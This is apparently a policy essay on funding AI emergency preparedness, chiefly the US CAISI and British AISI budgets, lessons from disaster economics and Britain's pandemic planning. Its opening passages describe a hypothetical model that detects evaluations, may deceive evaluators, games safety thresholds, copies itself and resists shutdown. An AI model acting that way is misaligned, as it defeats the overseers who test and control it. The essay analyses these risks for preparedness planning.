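Loss of control is a much harder case. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, a company's newest model makes its AI research about ten times faster. Tests show that the model can find flaws in the software that contains it and can recognise when it is being evaluated. It behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were planning to deceive them. The company lets it do much of the research anyway because it fears a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. By the end, the model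 can copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

A plan could help a good deal early in this scenario. The worried employees could have a number to call, an inspector could already be in the building, and the government and the company could have agreed on what would make the company stop. Once copies of the model are running on unknown computers, officials could still look for them, ask data centres to disconnect them and help network owners repair the flaws the copies exploit. Whether any of that would work depends on how much more capable the model is than the people trying to stop it.

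Whether containment is worth funding depends on how one expects the first escapes to go. Someone who expects them to be clumsy has good reason to pay for it. The break-in at Hugging Face ended without a catastrophe, and investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done. Someone who expects a far more capable model to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it will think a response team nearly useless, and would rather spend the money on control research or on slowing development. Sceptics of the whole scenario would fund none of these. Wasil and colleagues concede that their threats become considerably less likely if all their assumptions are false, but argue that a government should prepare for plausible dangers without waiting for certainty. This is a fair argument for writing a plan but a weaker one for an expensive programme, because plausible dangers are easy to think of.

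A model that can recognise a test might behave well enough to stay below an agreed threshold. One solution is to tie the threshold to something harder for the model to fake, such as how much research the company lets it do without human review. Another is to treat the threshold as crossed when evaluators admit they can no longer tell whether the model is deceiving them. A company would find that embarrassing to report, so the government would need to require reporting in advance.

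Switching off a popular model could also cause an emergency. Britain's 2026 risk register has a new category, "digital resilience failure", for widespread outages like the one caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, which disrupted airlines, businesses and public services around the world. If hospitals relied on a model for scheduling or diagnosis, a shutdown order would disrupt them immediately. Ministers will be more willing to give that order if they know hospitals can manage without the model for a week.

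### Which to fund first

A hospital's ability to work offline is a form of general resilience, useful in many kinds of emergency. Model evaluators, a reporting line for developers, and staff who can trace an AI agent are specific to AI. Governments need both kinds of preparedness, but they rarely have the money to start everything at once.

The case for starting with general resilience is that it doesn't depend on predicting AI risks correctly. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises the 2021 Lords committee's argument that risks are becoming harder to predict, so the government should prepare society for emergencies in general instead of trying to forecast and mitigate each risk separately. The 2026 committee adds that preparing is cheaper than repairing, and puts the cost of recovering from cyberattacks at £14.7 billion a year. The losses are therefore large, but the figure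 doesn't show how much of them any particular backup would prevent.

The case for starting with AI-specific capacity is that general resilience limits the damage from an attack but doesn't stop it. AI-specific measures can also be cheap, so they can prevent more harm for the money even if they prevent less in total. Suppose that emergencies of all kinds cause 100 units of harm a year, and that AI causes ten of those units. A general programme that costs ten units of money and cuts all harm by 20% prevents 20 units of harm, or two for each unit spent. An AI team that costs one unit of money and halves the harm from AI prevents five. The general programme prevents four times as much harm in total, but the AI team is the better first purchase because it prevents more for each unit spent. That remains true as long as AI causes more than four of the 100 units.

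The result depends most on the halving, which is an invented figure. A halving is believable for a reporting line or an agreed shutdown procedure in an ordinary AI-enabled cyberattack, where hours matter and the developer is willing to help. For a model that has escaped and is evading detection, the true reduction could be close to zero. On this evidence, governments should first settle the cheap AI-specific matters, including who is in charge, what they may order and what developers must report, and then put most of the remaining money into general resilience.

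A large standing team for AI emergencies is harder to justify. It might spend years with nothing to respond to while AI companies hired away its best people. A government could address this by having the team work on ordinary cyberattacks, which would keep its members in practice and make them somewhat useful even if the larger emergency never came.

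## What governments spend against what they warn of

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of about $10 million a year, the same as in fiscal 2024. Britain gives its AI Security Institute (AISI) several times as much. Neither government publishes its total spending on preparing for AI emergencies, so the gap between their warnings and their spending is hard to measure.

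### Three years at $10 million

| Step | Sum for CAISI | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 budget | $10 million | One year | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2025 budget | $10 million | One year | Enacted |
| Fiscal 2026 budget, January 2026 | Up to $10 million | One year | Enacted |
| President's request, spring 2026 | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| House appropriations bill, 13 May 2026 | No separate figure in NIST's summary | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed; committee approved |
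| H.R. 9363, 25 June 2026 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Proposed authorisation; committee approved |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363, same day | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Proposed, then withdrawn |
| Stopgap law, to 11 December 2026 | Roughly the 2026 rate | Part of fiscal 2027 | Enacted |
| Senate appropriations draft, 12 November 2026 | No separate figure in the committee's summary | Fiscal 2027 | Proposed; committee draft |

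CAISI can spend only the enacted sums. The other figures reflect opinions about what it should get, some of them from influential people.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts CAISI's funding at $10 million for each of the three years. Congress didn't choose that sum anew for fiscal 2025, which it funded with a full-year continuing resolution, but it did for fiscal 2026. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending act, which set a minimum for NIST's AI spending ("no less than" $55 million) and capped the portion for work through CAISI ("up to" $10 million).

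NIST's accounts appear to have had room for more CAISI funding. Congress also used them that year to pay for $663 million of projects that individual members had requested, about 66 times CAISI's maximum funding.

H.R. 9363, a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee advanced it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer blamed a House rule on spending ceilings for the failure to secure a larger sum that month. Both explanations may be true, since the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported an increase but wanted to avoid anything that might delay the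 bill.

H.R. 9363 could hinder the President's request for CAISI. The administration wants $27 million for 2027, but the bill would cap the appropriation at $20 million. If Congress passed it unamended, CAISI's supporters would have to get around the cap in their own bill to fund the request in full.

The $27 million comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which adds $16 million to a base of $11 million. NIST doesn't explain why the base is $1 million above the enacted ceiling. In June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gave a total of $28 million. The extra million is probably inflation. NIST's whole AI programme would grow by $16 million from a 2027 base that already allows for rising costs, or by $17 million from its 2026 level, and the June presentation seems to have used the $17 million figure.

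The House bill leaves little money for the increase. Gates and Szakal put the House figure for NIST's laboratory programmes at $725.4 million, down from $843.9 million in 2026 and within $4 million of the President's request. The request makes room for CAISI by cutting other work, including $29.5 million from quantum research and $20.4 million from biotechnology. House members who want CAISI to get its $27 million would have to accept similar cuts or find more money.

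The Senate text of 12 November was a draft for the committee to work on before a vote. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary from the Republican majority, lists $1.1 billion for NIST. The bill summary in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. As in 2026, any limit or minimum for CAISI would belong in the statement's detailed instructions to NIST. The senators still have to reach agreement with the House on whatever they want for CAISI.

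For now, CAISI depends on the stopgap that President Trump signed on 2 September, which runs from 1 October to 11 December. Over those 72 days, CAISI would get about $2 million at its present rate, compared with $5.3 million at the rate in the request. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that Patty Murray, the Democrat who is likely to oversee Senate appropriations next year, wants another stopgap until her party takes over both chambers. Others see the recent run of Senate bills as a sign that Congress might finish its spending bills in December. If Congress does neither, agencies without a budget will have to shut down, as they did for 43 days last autumn.

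A second stopgap could include an exception for CAISI. The White House has already sent Congress its list of requests, and Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* mentions munitions, missile defence and a new battleship from it. The list may also contain civilian items, which a defence newspaper would be less likely to report. But CAISI is competing with programmes that have much larger constituencies.

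Even enacted funding can go unspent. In a "pocket rescission", the President asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to answer. When senators negotiated the current stopgap in August, Murray regretted that it didn't restrict this practice, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

### What another $16 million would buy

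NIST wants to use the increase to fund 34 new posts, including five scientists to run evaluations and two specialists in offensive cyber work. Most of the technical posts would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that such people could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested hiring them for "tours of duty". Salaries and benefits would take up $5.1 million in the first year, less than a third of the increase. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, other services, equipment and utilities.

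The submission also includes an official estimate of what the money would produce, which is unusual in this field. With the increase, CAISI would publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, instead of four. By 2029, it would publish 12 instead of five.

The target of eight reports is useful to appropriators, but the administration undermined it almost immediately by halting CAISI's public reports. CAISI could miss the target while doing more work than ever, or meet it with eight thin reports. Congress would learn more about whether anyone was safer from a count of the tests completed before a model's release, or of the flaws that developers fixed as a result.

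A sceptical appropriator could also ask whether NIST can spend the money. In fiscal 2025, its AI programme committed $38.2 million of its $51 million, about three-quarters. It had 81 posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. NIST planned to use the leftover funds in 2026 and commit $70 million, well above that year's funding of $56 million. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and CAISI may have spent its share promptly. Still, they suggest that hiring could hold CAISI back for a while even if Congress funded it generously. Roll Call reports that Obernolte also offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

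The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Obernolte told Kratsios that CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed it could use more resources but didn't give a figure. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million in one year would probably leave a lot of money unspent. Spreading the increase over three or four years, with a published list of the tests each step would pay for, would be easier to defend.

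### A tenth, an eighth or a sixth of AISI?

Published comparisons put CAISI's budget at a tenth, an eighth or a sixth of AISI's. Each figure is easy to reproduce, but they can't all be right for the same year and definition.

The British government first announced £100 million, to cover more than one year, for the taskforce that became AISI. In 2023 it also promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. AISI has since put its budget at £66 million a year. The £500 million that Downing Street mentioned in November covers much more than testing, so it can't simply be added to AISI's total.

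| AISI figure | CAISI figure | Pounds converted to dollars? | CAISI's share of AISI's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million, initial investment | $10 million a year | No | A tenth |
| £66 million a year | $11 million, NIST's base | Yes, at $1.33 | An eighth |
| £66 million a year | $11 million, NIST's base | No | A sixth |
| £66 million a year | $10 million, enacted | Yes, at $1.33 | About a ninth |
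| £66 million a year | $27 million, requested | Yes, at $1.33 | Just under a third |

The three published comparisons may rest on other calculations, but the exchange rate alone can't explain the spread between them. $10 million is a tenth of £66 million only if a pound is worth $1.52, and a sixth only if it is worth 91 cents. About a ninth is the fairest figure for yearly budgets, and an eighth is close enough for most purposes.

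The scope of each budget could matter more than its currency. AISI helps fund outside research on making models behave as intended, and if those grants come from the £66 million, the gap in spending on testers is smaller than the gap between the totals. CAISI can draw on staff elsewhere in NIST whose salaries come from other budget lines. Comparisons will probably get harder because AISI is moving to another department and its money will move with it.

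The American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's, so as a share of national income, America's CAISI gets about a seventieth of what Britain's AISI does. This is a poor way to compare testing budgets, because evaluating a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. Adjusting for a country's size makes more sense for hospital backups, since a country with five times as many people needs many more of them.

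The European Commission has said its AI Office employs more than 125 people, and NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026. These totals are hard to compare because the AI Office also promotes European AI and helps administer the EU's AI Act, which requires lawyers and economists as well as testers. Neither total shows how many people can test whether a new model could break into a hospital's computer systems.

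### Why nobody can state the total

Testing is the easiest part of preparedness to find in a budget. The rest is funded through programmes for cybersecurity, biosecurity, defence and science. Budget officials sometimes compile a "crosscut", a table of what every agency spends on one purpose, but there is none for AI preparedness.

A total for government spending on AI preparedness would be hard to produce. Suppose CISA staff help a hospital close a flaw in its network. The repair keeps out criminals whether or not they use AI agents, so an analyst could count all of its cost as AI preparedness, none of it, or some share. Counting the full cost of all such work would credit the government with billions of dollars of AI preparedness that it would have bought anyway, while counting only programmes with AI in their names would miss most of what would help the hospital.

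The President's fiscal 2027 budget request would raise or lower preparedness funding depending on which programmes are counted. It would increase CAISI's budget by $16 million, cut CISA's by $385 million, and shrink NIST's cybersecurity and biotechnology programmes.

| What counts as AI preparedness | Total change in the 2027 request |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Up $16.1 million |
| CAISI and NIST's cybersecurity programme | Up $11.5 million |
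| Those two and NIST's biotechnology programme | Down $8.9 million |
| Those three and CISA | Down $393.9 million |

The last two rows certainly include too much. NIST's biotechnology programme, for example, spends much of its effort on helping companies make medicines. But if only 4.2% of the value of what CISA would lose lies in protection against AI-enabled attacks, that loss cancels CAISI's whole gain, and any larger share reverses the result.

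The administration replies that a smaller CISA would concentrate on protecting networks, which implies that the cuts would fall on less useful work. If so, the true share could be below 4.2%. A list of the activities CISA would stop, with the cost of each, would help to settle this. The total of 867 posts to be cut doesn't help, because it counts an unfilled public relations post the same as one held by an experienced incident responder.

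MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the Senate's Treasury bill would give the department 30 days to explain how each project in its cybersecurity account supports its strategy. A similar plan from CISA that listed AI separately would show some of the relevant spending, but it would leave out the Pentagon, the health agencies and everything that states and hospitals spend themselves.

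British spending is also hard to total because it comes from separate budgets. A hospital's new backup system is paid for from a health budget, and a technical team that deals with cyberattacks is paid for from another. The £500 million in the Budget is a sign of intent, but an outsider can't compare it with any American figure without knowing how much of it is new, how many years it covers and who gets it.

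### Next to the money for building AI

Budget requests for developing and using AI are far larger. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The infrastructure request alone is about 1,700 times the request for CAISI.

Critics can fairly use this to show that the federal government will request very large sums when it thinks AI matters. It also shows that $27 million, or even $100 million, is too small for affordability to be the main objection. Opponents of that spending presumably think the money would be wasted, someone else should pay, or testing might slow American companies down.

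The ratio doesn't show how much funding CAISI needs. A safety measure can be adequate and still cost far less than what it protects, as a smoke alarm does. Testing mostly requires skilled staff and computing time, while spending on AI infrastructure covers buildings, chips and electricity. If chip prices doubled, the ratio would look worse even if the tests stayed the same.

The $46 billion is also a request for large, one-time investments, whereas CAISI's $27 million is for a single year of running costs. The administration wants Congress to pass the $46 billion as part of a $350 billion package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, has said that Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, so it may never provide the $46 billion that way. Although building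 AI is popular in Washington, Congress has already refused the Energy Department's AI and quantum office a separate budget.

Some of the infrastructure could improve preparedness. Testers need computing power to run hundreds of agents at once, and network defenders increasingly need models of their own. If the Pentagon let CAISI use a small part of a government-owned data centre, the access might be worth more than several million dollars in cash. Without such an agreement, none of the $46 billion should count as preparedness.

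The work CAISI can't do is a better test of whether it has enough money. NIST's estimate of four reports instead of eight is a crude measure. A list of the models CAISI wanted to test but couldn't, with the reason for each, would be much better because it would separate the tests missed for lack of staff from those missed because developers refused access.

### Does the budget contradict the threat assessment?

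The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a London think tank, claims that the intelligence agencies warn of a danger in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment but that the federal budget directs money elsewhere.

The claim that spending does not match warnings is strongest for civilian cyber defence. CISA is one of the main agencies that protect civilians from the hostile states and criminals in the assessment. A large cut to CISA and a $4.5 million cut to NIST's cybersecurity programme are hard to reconcile with a warning that attackers are getting better tools.

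It is much weaker for AI testing, where the administration asked for more than twice the existing budget. Part of the increase would pay for studying Chinese models, which someone worried about foreign adversaries would want. The Senate draft would give the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced technology, $414 million, about 15 times the request for CAISI. A government that thinks the main danger is China getting ahead might conclude from these figures, and from the $46 billion, that the budget follows the warning quite closely.

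Whether spending matches the warnings depends on which warning the critic has in mind. The budget provides serious funding for rivalry between states. It provides less for protecting a hospital from a criminal using an AI agent, and hardly anything specifically for defending against an agent that attacks without instructions. The intelligence agencies are unlikely to have pressed for funding against uninstructed attacks, because their assessment is about adversaries.

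Comparing the two documents from a single year is also a little unfair, because much of the 2027 request was in place before the 2026 assessment came out. Agencies start preparing their requests early. In June 2026, NIST was already working on its fiscal 2028 request, more than a year before that fiscal year begins. The request due in February 2027 will be a fairer test. If it cuts CISA again without explaining which defences against AI-enabled attacks would survive, the institute will have a stronger case.

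A budget request doesn't establish what the government will spend. For fiscal 2026, the President proposed cutting the agencies in the Commerce, Justice and science bill by an average of 18%, and Congress largely refused. NIST's main research account received $492 million more than he had requested, though individual members' projects made up most of the difference. Showing that the country ignored its own warning therefore requires appropriations figures, and preferably spending figures.

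### The case for letting industry pay

There is a reasonable argument that public budgets for AI safety should be small. AI companies create the risk, earn the revenue, and know their models better than anyone. If taxpayers fund the testing, they cover a cost that should be part of the product's price. Companies can also pay salaries that CAISI can't. On this view, the government should set expectations, let developers hire competent outsiders to check them, and keep a small staff of its own. The administration's reliance on auditors hired by the companies suggests that it already leans this way.

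Making developers pay could work well for much of the testing. A developer that has to pay for a thorough evaluation before each release has a reason to build models that pass the first time. Public money would also be a poor substitute for repairs that only the developer can make.

But an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract may be reluctant to report bad news, and a government without its own testers will struggle to notice if problems go unreported. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's models would also have been hard to obtain through audits that developers pay for, since a Chinese company has little reason to pay an American auditor to publish its models' weaknesses.

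A public agency can be large even when industry pays for it. The same Senate draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), provides $5.2 billion for the Patent and Trademark Office, which is funded mostly by user fees. It would also have the International Trade Administration raise $12 million of its budget from fees. Congress could charge AI developers for tests in a similar way, but while testing is voluntary, a company could avoid the fee by declining the test.

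The argument fits some of what the American government has decided. The administration deliberately proposed the cut to CISA and defended it. CAISI's $10 million looks much less deliberate. The President asked for more, his science adviser supported that, and the chairman of the House Science Committee wanted to authorise a larger sum. None of them argued that $10 million was the right amount because industry should cover the rest. Obernolte said he withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew what CAISI needed to do its job, and that explains the figure better than either a considered choice or simple neglect.

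The argument is weakest for preparedness in public services. A developer might pay to test whether its model can attack hospitals, and a court might one day make it pay for the damage. But it won't buy offline backups for a public hospital in advance, especially when the attacker could be using a competitor's model. Either the hospital buys them from its own budget, which leaves less for nurses and scanners, or the government pays.

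## Why identified risks stay unfunded

Hardly anyone argues against offline backups for public hospitals, yet governments leave a lot of protection like this unfunded. There are five common explanations. Voters reward relief more than prevention. No department is responsible for the risk. The costs come now, while the benefits come later and often go unseen. Uncertainty gives each official a reason to wait. The people who would pay for the measure lobby against it. All five could be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, appointing a minister for AI risk won't help much if the main problem is that voters never notice prevention.

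### What voters reward

The best-known evidence about voters comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). It covers the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and records, for each county, the vote for the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending over the three years before the election. It separates relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness spending, such as flood defences and emergency planning.

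The researchers then compared each county with itself in other years, after allowing for national swings. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000. They found no detectable gain from preparedness spending. Over roughly the same period, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

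Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the 1% rise, about $6.7 million, saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences keep working in later cycles, so they added those savings too, after deducting 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear, which brought the value of a dollar of preparedness to about $15.

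Even if every other input is right, the study's standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 figure. The figure is also an average over projects that officials chose to fund, and the next project on the list would probably achieve less. It can't be applied to AI, because it is based on two decades of flood and storm records.

Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not preparedness spending or relief spent on shared goods, such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, the study can't show whether voters dislike preparedness or just favour direct payments. AI preparedness has the same disadvantage, because spending on work such as model evaluation doesn't pay individual voters directly.

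In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that other researchers have read too much into this result, because voters who would like more flood defences still can't reward one they have never heard of. Gilens and his colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

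In a survey, though, everyone learns exactly what the governor did, which is rare in real elections, so the researchers also looked at ballot measures. Voters approved 82% of the disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures from legislatures. This is encouraging, but there were only 11 prevention measures, and one more defeat would have put their approval rate slightly below the average.

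The two studies are easier to reconcile than they seem, because voters may want prevention but fail to notice it. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that presidents and governors lose votes after severe weather damage, but that voters respond far more to what those officials do about it. Politicians may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor) found that the American public is equally interested in preparedness and relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on that study, says legislators typically think people care more about relief.

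In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact made preparedness visible by giving 57 American communities up to $1 million each and involving local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra compared the 2000 election with 1996 and found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because they couldn't rule out other differences between the places. Short's advice to officials in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) also depends on visibility. He expects little backlash if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what it is meant to avoid.

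### Why a sensible voter might punish prevention

Voters might also have good reasons not to reward prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention but re-elect them anyway. They do so because they can't see a politician's motives.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 mayors, and 20 would build flood defences whether or not the town needs them, to enrich a friend's construction company. The other 80 would build only if the town needs them, which is true in 30% of towns. Voters can see the building work but can't judge the need. If all the mayors did as they wished, 20 crooked mayors and 24 honest ones would build, so a mayor who builds would have a 45% chance of being crooked. A challenger has only a 20%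 chance of being crooked, so a sensible voter would replace a mayor who builds.

Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs expect this, so they don't build defences, even in towns that need them. Corrupt mayors don't build them either, to avoid suspicion. Voters now know that their town is badly protected, but they have no reason to sack the mayor, because any successor would face the same temptation and suspicion.

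A model like this shows that the pattern could arise without foolish voters, but not that it does. Andrews, Delton and Kline tested part of the idea in *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), an experiment in which players contributed money to prevent a simulated disaster. One player, the leader, knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders stood to gain from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and contributed less.

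The survey evidence suggests the opposite. When Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption as a reason to prefer relief, respondents found it less persuasive than several other reasons, and even people with little trust in government prioritized prevention. Perhaps people worry less about government in general than about a particular leader who stands to gain.

Like the mayors, AI companies know the most about the danger but may also gain from the rules they ask for. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this. An independent tester that publishes its results can help people tell requests based on real need from self-interested ones. The halt to CAISI's public reports reduced that help.

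Voters who do react to a disaster aren't necessarily irrational either. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) uses another formal model to show that rational voters can respond to a shock because they learn something about the incumbent from it. For example, voters can learn from a flood whether the mayor maintained the pumps, even if nobody could have prevented the flood.

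### Ownership, delay and waiting

When no department owns a risk, each can hope another will pay to address it. The best evidence in AI policy is the decision on Mythos and Fable, which several powerful people wanted to make although nobody had a settled duty to act on the tests. But clear ownership may not be enough, because the owner may have no money, or no authority over the departments that need to spend it. CAISI has been clearly placed within the Commerce Department throughout, yet its budget stayed at $10 million.

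Delayed benefits can discourage funding because a minister who pays for protection this year may be out of office before it prevents anything, and nobody will see the disaster that didn't happen. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees. According to Healy and Malhotra, the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit in 2005. Even Katrina held people's attention only briefly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

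Impatience doesn't explain very well why identified risks stay unfunded. Healy and Malhotra found that voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term than for other projects. The main benefit of airport security is also as invisible as that of a levee, yet governments spent heavily on it after the attacks of September 2001, perhaps because every passenger sees the scanners.

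When a risk is uncertain, each official can justify waiting for somebody else to act. The agency wants to know what Congress will fund before it plans, while Congress wants to see the plan before it funds anything. Even mild hesitation compounds across steps. If a finding has an 80% chance of getting through each of the seven steps from assessment to audit, and the steps are independent, it has only a 21% chance of getting through them all.

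The clearest AI example is Jay Obernolte's amendment to raise CAISI's budget, which he withdrew because there was no agreed figure. Waiting can be the right choice, particularly before a purchase that is hard to undo, but a missing figure is a poor reason to wait when nobody has the job of working it out. Congress could have asked CAISI for a costed plan at any time in the previous two years.

### The people who would pay

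The lobbying explanation goes back at least to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A safety rule might cost one developer hundreds of millions of dollars and make each citizen only slightly safer, so the developer has far more reason to hire lobbyists than any citizen does.

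In 2024, for example, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI, Meta and others lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. This doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the veto. Newsom said the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their use was, an objection someone could hold without being lobbied.

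Lobbying also explains a lack of rules better than a lack of funding. Taxpayers would fund a larger CAISI, and a developer might welcome free tests. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill to write CAISI into law, which doesn't suggest powerful opposition. Resistance to a larger budget is more likely to come from people who don't object to CAISI but want the same money, such as the quantum researchers whose programme the President's request would cut to free up funds for it.

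### The pandemic Britain had planned for

Britain's experience with Covid-19 is a hard test for most of these explanations, because the government had identified the danger, assigned responsibility for it and rehearsed its response. Pandemic influenza had been at or near the top of the National Risk Register since the first public edition in 2008. In the 2017 edition, officials wrote that pandemic influenza could infect up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, but they expected only up to 100 deaths from other new infectious diseases.

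In October 2016, about 950 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise that began in the seventh week of an imaginary flu pandemic. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons, several of them about social care, which could not have looked after all the patients hospitals would need to discharge. Earlier that year, health officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, which left them with questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020.

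Ministers responded to the results by setting up a board to improve readiness for pandemic flu, and officials drafted emergency legislation that later became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. The government kept paying for stockpiles of antiviral drugs and protective equipment, and for a contract to supply flu vaccine. But it didn't build up enough spare capacity in social care, or a system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. In June 2019, its scientific advisers recommended adding gowns to the stockpile, but the National Audit Office later found that the stockpile contained none when Covid-19 arrived.

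From 2018, the government moved emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the 22 Cygnus lessons by June 2020. Michael Gove, the minister who had run the no-deal planning, told the inquiry that this planning had made Britain better prepared for the pandemic, and some of the crisis training probably did carry over.

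Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, found in her first report, published in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and focused on coping with the effects of flu, with little on stopping a disease from spreading. She called the planning system labyrinthine, and criticised ministers for not challenging their advisers enough and the advisers for thinking too much alike.

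Hallett's ten recommendations included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results, and a new independent statutory body to check on preparedness. She also wanted the Cabinet Office, instead of a single lead department, to take charge of emergencies that affect the whole country. In January 2025, the government accepted much of this at least in part. It ran the national exercise, called Pegasus, that autumn, but its January reply didn't commit it to creating the independent body.

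The ownership explanation fits this failure better than uncertainty or industry lobbying, as long as ownership includes authority. The health department was responsible for the risk, but much of the remedy depended on care homes, schools and councils that it didn't control. Officials had no serious doubt that another flu pandemic would come, and no industry had an obvious reason to lobby against buying gowns.

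The role of voters is harder to judge. Malhotra argued in Good Authority that America was poorly prepared for a pandemic largely because politicians gain little or nothing from preparing. British politicians have the same incentives, but voters could hardly punish ministers for neglecting a report the ministers had kept secret.

Delay best explains Britain's lack of pandemic preparation, though a competing deadline also mattered. The government moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit because it had a date and a pandemic didn't. Warnings about AI, such as AISI's letter to Andy Burnham, usually don't give ministers a date either. Funding preparedness also isn't enough if officials plan for the wrong version of the risk. Britain had large stocks of flu drugs, but they didn't work against a coronavirus.

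### What the summer of 2026 changed

The Hugging Face break-in and the similar incidents at Anthropic gave legislators something more concrete than a forecast. The main official responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Response | New public money |
|---|---|---|
| July | Obernolte says CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year | None |
| 2 September | President Trump signs the stopgap budget | None for CAISI, which stays at roughly its 2026 rate |
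| 29 September | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | None |
| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | None announced |
| 12 November | Senate appropriators release their draft for the Commerce Department | No separate figure for CAISI in the summary |
| 16 November | Senate appropriators ask the Treasury for a briefing on AI risks to banks | None; the draft holds its main cybersecurity account level |
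| 19 November | House members launch a caucus on AI safety | None |
| By 30 November | The British Budget includes £500 million for testing, cyber defences and public services | Yes, though the new portion is unclear |
| 30 November | Burnham announces a Cabinet committee on AI | None beyond the Budget |

In the United States, the incidents had led to statements, bills, a task force and a request for a briefing by early December, but Congress had not enacted a funding increase for CAISI. The main proposals for an increase, from the President and Obernolte, came before the break-in. Britain did find money, but a new Prime Minister and AISI's findings on models such as Mythos are at least as plausible an explanation as the incidents.

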